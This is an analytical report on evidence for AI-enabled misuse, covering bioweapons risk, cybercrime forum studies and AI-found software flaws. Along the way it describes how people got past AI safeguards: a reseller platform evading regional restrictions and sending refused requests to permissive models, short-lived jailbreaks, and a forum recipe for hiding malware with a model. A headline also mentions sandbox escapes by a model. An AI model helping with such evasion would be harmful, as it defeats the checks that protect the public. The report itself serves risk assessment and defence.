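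Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and concluded that expertise was a bigger obstacle than materials or equipment. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so written instructions are never enough, and the necessary knowledge builds up in teams that work together for years and correct one another's mistakes. A programme's success depends on how well its organisation lets people create and share that knowledge. Secrecy hinders this by splitting staff into groups that cannot talk freely and cutting them off from outside specialists. On this account, Aum failed because it lacked a functioning scientific community, even though it could afford a laboratory.

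If she is right, a chatbot removes only part of the difficulty, because it can supply information but can't give a team years of shared practice or competent managers. It might ease one problem that secrecy creates, since a member of a covert group can ask a model a question without approaching a human expert. That advantage is smaller on a commercial service whose operator monitors conversations than with an open-weight model.

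The use of the vaccine strain could also be explained by a lack of knowledge, which good advice can sometimes correct. Better advice might likewise have rescued some of the bad cloning plans in the novice trial. Manheim attributes the limited death toll in the subway attack partly to poor planning of the release. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of such attacks is less well understood than the laboratory side, and most evaluations concentrate on the laboratory.

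Aum shows that money, scientists and intent don't guarantee success. The case doesn't settle which of the things the group lacked mattered most, and a single group from thirty years ago can't show how a similar one would fare with a current model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) argues that organised groups can turn better information into practical capacity by pooling their skills, while lone actors mostly stay limited by expertise and physical execution. It treats insiders as a separate danger, since someone in Ivins's position already has the access that other safeguards exist to deny.

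### How much two quiet years are worth

Suppose that serious biological attacks, ones that kill or sicken people, happened about once a decade before AI, a rate of 0.1 a year. The Rajneeshee poisoning and the anthrax letters alone would give about half that since 1984, and a looser definition would give more. If attacks occur independently and at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T years is

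P(no attacks) = e^(−rT)

At 0.1 attacks a year, the chance of two years without an attack is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If AI had quadrupled the rate to 0.4 a year, the chance would be e^(−0.8), or 45%. We would therefore expect two years without an attack if AI has had no effect, but they are quite likely even if it has had a large one. They favour "no effect" over "four times as many attacks" by 82 to 45, or about 1.8 to 1.

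Evidence of that strength should change an opinion only slightly. Someone who began 70% sure that AI had quadrupled the rate of attacks, with "no effect" as the only alternative, would still be 56% sure after two years without an attack. It would take ten such years to produce 20-to-1 evidence against a quadrupled rate, and thirty to produce it against a doubled rate.

The rule of three gives the highest rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with T years of no events. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives almost exactly 3/T. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the absence of attacks since then rules out only rates above about 0.75 a year, which is seven and a half times the assumed historical rate.

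Even this overstates what the absence of attacks shows, because the calculation treats the four years as equally informative. The models of 2023 were much weaker than those of late 2026. If AI became useful to an attacker only in the past six months, T is half a year and the rule gives an upper limit of six attacks a year. Attacks also take time to prepare, so one that somebody began planning with a recent model might not be visible yet.

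By the same arithmetic, a first attack would be only modest evidence that the rate had quadrupled. The chance of at least one attack in two years is 18% at the old rate and 55% at the quadrupled rate, so an attack would favour the higher rate by 3 to 1. Clear evidence that the attacker had relied on AI would be much more informative than the attack alone.

Plots would be more informative than attacks because they are more common. At the Maryland database's rate of about four events a year, we would expect about 8 in two years, and about 32 if the rate quadrupled. Random variation would rarely make one rate look like the other. But the data Tin and colleagues analysed stop in 2020, before chatbots arrived, and a later rise could also come from police looking harder for plots.

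Another approach is to predict what a first attack will look like instead of how often attacks will happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Juelich and their co-authors published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. It also examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and sketches two hypothetical scenarios. One well-documented attack could confirm or refute such predictions, whereas testing a claim about the yearly rate of attacks needs decades of data. But the predictions can't be scored until an attack occurs.

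### Five cases from Anthropic

There is now some evidence from the stages before an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence.

- Virologists reached Claude through a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. One request concerned a grant application for work at a military research institute that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked it, and the platform's developer later sent refused requests to more permissive models.
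- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filter confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical.
- A customer of a second reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. It concerned how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences.
- A researcher with state support built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated goal of finding new painkillers and other medicines.
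- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep descriptions of them vague in progress reports.

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research.

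Nearly every suspicious feature has a possible innocent explanation. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar interviewed in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), noted that the pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them. Military institutes, including American ones, fund research to protect their troops. Scientists might use intermediaries and false accounts to keep their work secret, or just because they are in blocked countries and want the best available tools. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations and funding, and whether the country has an active programme.

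Seeing only innocent-looking users doesn't rule out weapons work either. Anthropic notes that the Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If a modern state ran a similar programme, some of its scientists could describe their work to Claude honestly while contributing to a weapon.

In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact, and says there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. Anthropic's report as a whole, which also covers fraud and hacking, clearly supports that claim, but the claim goes further than the five biology cases do. Those cases establish that scientists evaded access rules and did research with dangerous potential, but not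 that any of them was trying to make a weapon.

The cases also can't fill the gap in the terrorism statistics, because most of these users had links to states and the Maryland database excludes state actors. The relevant history for them is that of government programmes, which were far more common. Millett and Snyder-Beattie find that at least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the last century. The cases don't provide a rate of misuse either, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

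### Few attackers, or one catastrophe

Specialists who agree on all of this still disagree about how worried to be. Some emphasise how few people want to commit biological attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he argues that if they gain an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

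Their disagreement is partly about whether skill or motive limits the number of attacks. Suppose 250 people in a large country would like to cause an epidemic, and one adult in a thousand has the training. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.25. If AI made one adult in fifty capable, that number would rise to 5 without anyone becoming more malicious. But if most of the 250 would choose a gun instead, or would give up during months of tedious laboratory work, the extra capability would change little. The historical record can't show which of these is right, because nearly everyone in it lacked either the skill or the motive.

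*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would do so within two to three years. They were judging risk, which depends on how bad an attack could be as well as on how many there are.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that the severity of the largest attacks outweighs their low probability. Past research suggests that deaths from chemical and biological terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−0.5). Attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 3.2 times less likely, so each tenfold larger size class contributes about 3.2 times as many expected deaths as the one below it. Most of the expected harm then comes from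 attacks so large that they may never have happened.

That conclusion depends heavily on the death toll at which the pattern stops. If the formula held exactly for attacks that kill at least one person, and no attack could kill more than 1,000 people, the average fatal attack would kill about 62. If the ceiling were a million, the average would be about 2,000. The historical data would look almost the same in both cases, because attacks near either ceiling would be so rare. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their extrapolation naive and offer it only as a rough guide to orders of magnitude.

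Zero is a reasonable forecast for the number of biological attacks next year, with or without AI. But forecasting deaths requires knowing how large an attack AI could make possible, and a record of 19 deaths in 31 years provides almost no information about that.

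## Cybercrime forums: AI coding help where ready-made tools already exist

Unlike would-be biological attackers, cybercriminals are common enough to study in large numbers, and many discuss their work on forums that anyone can join, so researchers can see what they think of AI. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) examined more than three years of these discussions and found that AI saved skilled offenders some time on ordinary programming but did little for beginners, who could already download or rent most of what they needed. Even after AI coding became common on the forums in early 2026, the researchers saw little sign that it was changing cybercrime much.

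### How the researchers read the forums

CrimeBB, a collection that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares with academics, holds more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. Some forums cover cybercrime in general, while others specialise in hijacked accounts, cheating at video games, romance scams or manipulating search results.

Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "model", and found 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. A word like "model" also matches many unrelated threads, so this total isn't a count of criminals discussing AI. The researchers used an open-weight model to sort the threads, and it put 97.3% of them under "other", meaning that they didn't clearly concern AI-assisted coding or hacking.

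Two researchers then analysed 3,203 threads. They had drawn 600 at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. The other 2,603 were all the threads that the model had linked to AI coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples mattered because the threads that the model picked were long and full of talk about AI coding, and on their own would have badly misrepresented what forum members do with AI.

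The study provides few usable numbers on adoption. The model labelled 106 threads as showing that AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle, but its finer labels like this one were almost always wrong. The researchers also grouped threads automatically by subject and found 11 subjects related to AI, which never had more than 100 threads a month. This is an undercount because the software failed to assign 43.7% of the threads from six boards devoted to AI to any subject. The findings therefore rest mainly on two people's informed reading of many conversations.

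### Time saved for people who could already code

The forum members who got the most out of AI knew how to program and split their projects into ordinary steps. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT produced one that worked the first time. These members used AI instead of looking up error messages and copying code from websites. Many of the success stories came from legal day jobs and hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or to meaningfully improve a payload, the part of a malicious program that does the damage.

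Beginners struggled to code with AI because they couldn't tell which part of the code had broken or explain the problem well enough for the AI to fix it. When one member posted instructions for using the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to hide malware from Windows' built-in antivirus, another replied that a security analyst could deal with work like that in an hour. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts, which other members sold, or gave away once the scripts became less effective.

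Products advertised as uncensored AI for criminals, such as WormGPT, attracted plenty of attention but few reports of success. In most posts about them, members asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. People who said they had developed one such product described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest fell from early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a mainstream model to ignore its restrictions. By late 2024 they were complaining that jailbreaks usually stopped working after a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards slow down misuse. Open-weight models avoid the problem of short-lived jailbreaks, but members found them slower and much less capable.

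AI spread furthest in schemes that were already automated and earned very little per unit, such as ad-funded spam blogs, fake social media accounts and hastily produced e-books. Some romance scammers used it too. The low-earning schemes had the most to gain because a small saving per unit can greatly increase their profit. If a spam page earns a dollar and AI cuts the cost of writing it from 90 cents to 10, the profit rises from 10 cents to 90. A gang expecting a ransom of 100,000 dollars would hardly notice the same saving.

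The gains didn't last for many of the people running these schemes. Spam bloggers reported falling income from 2024, partly because Google had begun answering searches with its own AI summaries, so fewer people clicked through to their pages. They responded by using AI to publish more pages, but they still had to edit the text and space out their posts so the platforms wouldn't recognise the automation and ban them.

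### Criminals can rent what they can't build

Early hackers mostly built their own tools. Some later sold them, but buyers needed help with setup, and sellers found they could make more money by running the tools themselves and charging for their use. Researchers call this arrangement cybercrime-as-a-service. A customer who wants to knock a website offline can pay a "booter" service to flood it with traffic, without knowing how the flood works. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes how renting lowered the skill barrier to nearly zero, which happened before anyone could ask a chatbot to write code.

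*Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2020) describes the work of running a cybercrime service, which includes keeping customers happy, avoiding the police, finding new hosting after a ban, and enforcing the service's own rules. This tedious work often limits growth more than programming does. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives an example from ransomware. The Cl0p group used a single flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to take data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. It then showed signs of struggling to manage them all, a problem that faster coding would not have solved.

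People also join these forums for company and status. Many members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied told the owners, in effect, that they had come to talk to humans and didn't want chatbots added to the site. A chatbot can explain a technique, but it can't give a newcomer a reputation or introduce them to partners. The researchers conclude that commentators have overstated AI's role in teaching people to hack.

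### Six stages in the growth of a crime

In *Silicon den* (2021), Anderson, Clayton and colleagues compare cybercriminals to technology company founders and set out six things that determine whether a new kind of crime takes off. Hughes and colleagues adopt this model but don't apply it to AI stage by stage. The last column below sorts Hughes and colleagues' findings, up to July 2026, under the six headings.

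| Stage | What it covers | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Technology and circumstances that make the crime possible | Capable models are easy to obtain |
| Barriers to entry | Skills and resources a beginner needs | Little, since beginners can rent tools |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to turn a working scheme into a large one | Cheaper spam pages, fake accounts and scam messages |
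| Bottlenecks | Whatever slows growth | Some routine administration, from 2026 |
| Defenders | Whether anyone is stopping the crime effectively | AI text hides signs of automation, but safeguards add friction |
| Saturation | Competition for victims, customers and traffic | More competition and lower earnings per page |

Coding help mostly affects barriers to entry, which the rental market for ready-made tools had already lowered. AI has done more at the third stage, but a scheme that anybody can expand cheaply soon reaches the last stage. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims because lonely people were turning to AI companions instead.

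Criminals also have less room to experiment than legitimate companies because they can't raise money from investors and have to fund every new idea from profits. Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a start-up with the finances of "an ice-cream stall". Gangs therefore have good reason to keep using methods that already make money. RUSI's analysis predicts that ransomware groups won't widely adopt AI agents unless their existing methods become much less profitable.

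### Why the total can stay flat

Uplift trials usually compare AI with web search, but offenders can also buy or rent tools. Suppose 5% of novices can build working malware with web search, and 40% can with AI. Researchers would correctly report U = 8. But if 90% can get an equivalent program working by renting it, the right comparison for a real offender is 40% against 90%, a ratio of about 0.44, and most novices would do better to rent than to use AI.

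The total may barely move even if most offenders do switch to AI. Let a be the share of offenders who adopt it, and let g be the number of crimes each adopter commits compared with before. If everyone used to commit crimes at the same rate, the total changes by a factor of

1 + a(g − 1)

Suppose offenders spend a tenth of their working time on programming, and AI halves that time. By Amdahl's law, g is 1/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 1.05. If 80% of them adopt AI, total crime rises by only about 4%, but AI plays a part in about 81% of it. An investigator who could recognise every use of AI would see an enormous increase in AI-related crime, even though the number of victims had hardly changed.

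This assumes that offenders use the time they save to commit more crimes. If they take the time off instead, the total doesn't rise. It could rise by more than 4% if AI made criminal services cheaper and brought in new customers. Hughes and colleagues saw many complaints in 2026 about falling prices for software work, so this could happen, though they found no surge of new business.

There is some evidence that cybercrime totals rose. Luu and Samuel, in *Unintentional Consequences* (2025), analysed about 464 million reported malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams. Hughes and colleagues note that these measures increased after ChatGPT's release. But a before-and-after comparison can't isolate AI's effect. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month ChatGPT came out, and the number of reports can also grow because more people report. The increase is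 a reason not to treat flat totals as established, but it doesn't show that AI coding help caused more crime.

### Two imagined futures

Hughes and colleagues describe two scenarios as upper and lower limits on how far AI might transform cybercrime. In the upper one, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, one person can buy a packaged set of AI agents that does most of the work of a criminal gang. Offenders would then need far fewer of the specialists and support staff who now make up the cybercrime service economy.

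The lower scenario is "vibercrime", from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. Offenders adopt AI piecemeal for programming and basic administration. This makes it easier for beginners to start and lets one programmer maintain more projects, but criminals still sell much the same services in much the same way.

Until the end of 2025, beginners were not finding it much easier to start, so in that respect the forums fell short of even the lower scenario. The researchers saw hints of the upper scenario among people who run large numbers of fake accounts and websites. These people were already using automation against the platforms' detection systems, and AI extended what they were doing without replacing the people involved.

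### What other forum studies found

Collier helped write the six-stage model and the earlier work on boring jobs, so it isn't surprising that his 2026 study fits them. Two other teams provide a more independent check.

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied forum posts from January to July 2025. They worked with Flare Systems, a security company that monitors criminal forums, and narrowed 12,707 search results to 163 threads from 21 forums. About 45% of the threads came from XSS and Exploit, which admit members only by invitation or after strict vetting. The sample therefore includes some of the more skilled criminals who are missing from CrimeBB's open forums.

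These criminals had similar doubts. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 AI products made for crime, but forum members mentioned only six more than twice and dismissed several as scams or jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots. Members were more optimistic about using AI for fraud than for writing malware. For example, they discussed rehearsing scam calls with a chatbot and phoning victims with synthetic voices. Some worried that AI companies would pass their conversations to the police. The researchers concluded that criminal use of AI was still at "the experimental curiosity stage".

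Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted AI terms in about 373,000 posts and comments made between 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud-related sections of Dread, a large dark-web forum. Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards, but made up only 0.30% of the content. Of the 1,102 mentions, 682 were in the hacking section, three in the bank fraud section and five in the money-laundering section.

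Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the parts of the forum where members share knowledge. That seems too strong, given that AI terms appeared in only 1.04% of the hacking section's content. Their counts fit the view that offenders talk about AI mainly when discussing tools, and much less when discussing how to use them or collect the money. But a keyword count misses anyone who uses AI without mentioning it.

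### What forum posts can miss

State hackers and the most capable gangs have little reason to explain their methods on a forum. Dupont and colleagues had access to vetted forums, but warn that members keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves and that some posters are undercover security analysts. Other criminals have moved to private chats. Forum studies are therefore much better evidence about ordinary offenders than about the few who could do the most damage.

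Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI gave criminals a large advantage, somebody would be selling it, and the researchers would have seen the advertisements and tutorials. This is a reasonable argument about specialised criminal tools, because the forums have produced markets for almost everything else. It is less convincing when the useful product is an ordinary subscription to Claude or ChatGPT. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a person, others usually told them to use the AI companies' own agents. Because legitimate companies already sold the product, no criminal market for it developed, although there was a lively trade in discounted accounts.

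The paper also expresses scepticism about AI risk in general, calling artificial general intelligence "entirely hypothetical" and advising policymakers, "don't panic". To support its reading of the forums, it cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, but those tools dated from early 2025. The researchers' scepticism could have affected the results, because they had to judge which members' success stories were credible.

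They do have grounds for suspicion. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observed that people describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, however routine, because they have incentives to. A company that has lost its customers' data, for example, looks less careless if the attack seems sophisticated. Dupont and colleagues cite a more recent example, a 2025 report from MIT's business school that claimed 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Security professionals quickly debunked it. Hughes and colleagues also revised their paper when the forums changed, which counts in their favour.

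### What changed in 2026

The University of Edinburgh announced the results of the study's first version, which used data up to December 2025, under the headline *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. That headline is now out of date. Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026 and found that forum members had begun using Claude for coding on a large scale in January, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. The sample grew from 97,895 threads to 175,290. Some of that growth may come from changes in what the centre collected, but the growth is consistent with what the researchers read. Dupont and colleagues' description of AI as an experimental curiosity no longer applies to coding either.

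This change helps to separate two explanations of why earlier coding tests had so little visible effect on crime. Dupont and colleagues had stressed slow adoption, which they linked to distrust and unreliable products. If diffusion lag had been the main reason, crime should have become easier or more profitable once adoption took off. Hughes and colleagues instead found that AI coding had become standard and gave nobody much of an advantage. Forum members often announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. For ordinary programming, this favours substitution and bottlenecks over lag, although six months is a short time and forum posts can't be used to measure the number of victims.

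The finding that criminals had little use for AI agents has held up less well. Before 2026, the researchers saw almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal services. By July 2026, forum members were using some agents for routine administration and to control fake accounts. The data end before the rise in agent-run attacks that autumn, so the conclusion of "no major disruption" applies only up to mid-2026.

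Beginners were still complaining in 2026 that they couldn't get useful results from AI without expertise. That may change, because users don't have to find the errors themselves when an agent tests and repairs its own code. Even then, a beginner who wants to knock a website offline will have little reason to build a tool with AI if they can cheaply rent one that works.

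## Software flaws: many found by AI, few used by attackers

As far as the forum researchers could tell, criminals weren't using AI to discover new software flaws, but companies were using it to find thousands of flaws to fix. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws. By late May, the model had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By July, researchers had confirmed attacks using only one of them, according to *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use.

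Comparing 23,019 with 1 exaggerates the gap, because nearly all of the 23,019 flaws were still secret. But attackers also didn't use most of the flaws that were public in 2026, which secrecy can't explain.

### From a flaw to a victim

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its makers meant to prevent, such as reading private data. Finding one harms nobody by itself. Researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it and release a corrected version, called a patch. Somebody then publishes a description, normally under a number in the public catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). By convention, finders wait 90 days before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

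To use a software flaw, an attacker must first find it independently or read about it. They then need an exploit, a working method of using the flaw, and a target they can reach that runs the affected software and hasn't installed the patch. The target must also offer something the attacker wants enough to justify the attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

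A flaw is "exploited in the wild" once investigators know that attackers have used it against real targets. If attackers use it before a patch exists, it is a zero-day, and users can't protect themselves by updating. Releasing a patch helps attackers as well as users, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

Attackers can quickly exploit flaws that AI finds. In early 2026, an AI research agent made by Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

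### What Mythos could do

Project Glasswing is unusual as evidence of capability because the model, Mythos, found flaws in software that people use, which is the first step of a real attack. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos had rated serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and serious.

Anthropic's partners had similar success, finding more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own products in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model also wrote a working exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, it was the first model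 to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public because, it said, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. In June it gave more organisations access (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). A successor, Mythos 5.2, followed in November and is even better at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

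### Why so few findings became public

Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to the open-source findings. The May figures below combine its first update with *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
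| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

After a flaw is found, people have to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. Then the maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to design a patch. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no capacity to spare, and some asked it to slow down. Finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck in making software safer, so a large increase in flaws found led to a much smaller increase in patches.

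Some critics suspect the findings are also less impressive than they sound. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" in a blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

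That is far below the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic now counts as valid, but the two figures measure different things. Outside firms checked the findings behind Anthropic's figure, while the scanning service leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic also counts a flaw as valid if it is real but the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, or if someone else has already reported it. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells information about which flaws deserve attention. The patches are harder to dispute, and 629 is a substantial number of repaired flaws, though a small part of 37,966.

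Attackers who haven't found a flaw themselves can't use it until somebody publishes it, so the fairer comparison is with published flaws. VulnCheck had traced 126 of these to Project Glasswing by July. If attackers used 1.4% of them, which is VulnCheck's figure for flaws in general, about two would be exploited, so finding one exploited flaw is unremarkable. By 9 November VulnCheck had tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers had used two of them, fewer than the roughly six expected at a 1.4% rate, but many of the 442 had been public for only a few months.

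### Do attackers favour flaws that AI found?

To look beyond Anthropic, VulnCheck combined its own list with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for all flaws. VulnCheck concluded that its data gave no reason to think AI-found flaws were inherently more likely to attract attackers.

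The comparison is inexact because the 1.4% includes older flaws. VulnCheck calculated it by dividing the 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026 by the number of flaws published in those months, which must have been about 35,000. But 30% of the 495 were more than a year old, so they weren't among the 35,000. Attackers had used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, and about 350 of the 495 were less than a year old. The share of that half-year's new flaws already in use was therefore between 0.6% and 1.0%.

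Most of the AI-found flaws are presumably recent too, so attackers may have used them somewhat more often than other flaws of the same age. The evidence for this is weak, because with only 14 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

Half of the flaws that Google judged AI had probably found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's analysts think the difference is mostly because researchers point their AI agents at important systems. They also warn that public records undercount AI's discoveries, because the CVE catalogue has no standard label for them and cloud companies often repair their own services without publishing anything.

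### Two counts of exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published two months after VulnCheck's report, gave a more worrying impression. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 it recorded in all of 2025.

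The two organisations' totals for the same year differ about sevenfold. VulnCheck's 2025 figure in the table comes from a company press release (VulnCheck, 2026), and the monthly averages are calculated from the totals.

| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws, 2025 | 884 | 127 |
| Exploited flaws, 2026 | 495 (January–June) | 141 (January–August) |
| Monthly average, 2025 | 74 | 11 |
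| Monthly average, 2026 | 83 | 18 |
| Rise in monthly average | 12% | 67% |
| Exploited flaws as a share of disclosures, 2026 | 1.4% | 0.23% |

Different definitions explain part of the gap. VulnCheck counts a flaw in the period when evidence of exploitation first appears, however old the flaw is. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story on Google's report, describes that report's total as covering flaws "disclosed and exploited" within the period. Dropping every flaw more than a year old would cut VulnCheck's 495 to about 350, still far above Google's 141.

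Most of the rest probably comes from the sources. VulnCheck gathers reports widely, and 79 sources were each the first to report at least one of its 495 flaws. A third of the flaws were in content management systems, the software that runs many ordinary websites, and many of those were in add-ons for WordPress. Firms that protect WordPress sites, such as Patchstack and Wordfence, report such flaws in bulk. VulnCheck also runs deliberately vulnerable machines and watches who attacks them. These machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and the US government's cybersecurity agency had added only 12 of those 61 to its own list of exploited flaws.

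Google's list contains a much larger share of zero-days than VulnCheck's. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days in 2025 in its annual review, which it says combines its own investigations with reliable public reports. If those are among the 127, they make up about 70% of Google's list. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 29% of the flaws on its 2025 list on or before the day of publication. Google's figures are therefore more informative about capable attackers going after well-defended organisations, while VulnCheck's better represent other attacks, including the mass hijacking of small websites.

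More than half of the increase in Google's count of exploited flaws came from flaws that already had patches. Exploited flaws as a whole rose from an average of 10.5 a month to 18, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and write exploits faster, but the counts can't confirm this because they don't record whether an attacker used AI. The exploited flaws were also more serious than before, with the number Google rates as high-risk rising from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

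VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The median fell because the mix of older flaws changed, not because attackers began using new flaws sooner. Flaws more than a year old fell from 36% of the total to 30%, while those between one month and one year old rose from 26% to 32%. The number used within 31 days of publication stayed near 200, in line with 2024 and 2025, and the share used on or before publication day fell from 29% to 23%.

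VulnCheck's data support the claim that exploitation did not grow in step with disclosures in the first half of 2026. Google's data support the narrower claim that attackers used more of the serious, newly disclosed flaws that its analysts track. Google's data also extend into the summer, when disclosures were highest. Both organisations count exploited flaws rather than attacks or victims, so a flaw with one victim counts the same as the MOVEit flaw, which had more than a thousand.

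### The same rate on a larger base

Many people found VulnCheck's 1.3% reassuring because it matched the rate for other flaws. But the number of exploited flaws depends on how many flaws there are as well as on the rate:

exploited flaws = published flaws × share that attackers use

If attackers keep using the same share of disclosed flaws, the number they exploit will double when disclosures double. At Google's rate of 0.23%, attackers would exploit about 12 of the 5,045 flaws disclosed in January and about 25 of the 10,740 disclosed in August. For the number of exploited flaws to stay flat while disclosures double, the share that attackers use has to halve. AI-found flaws could therefore add a lot of work for defenders even if they are no more dangerous than other flaws.

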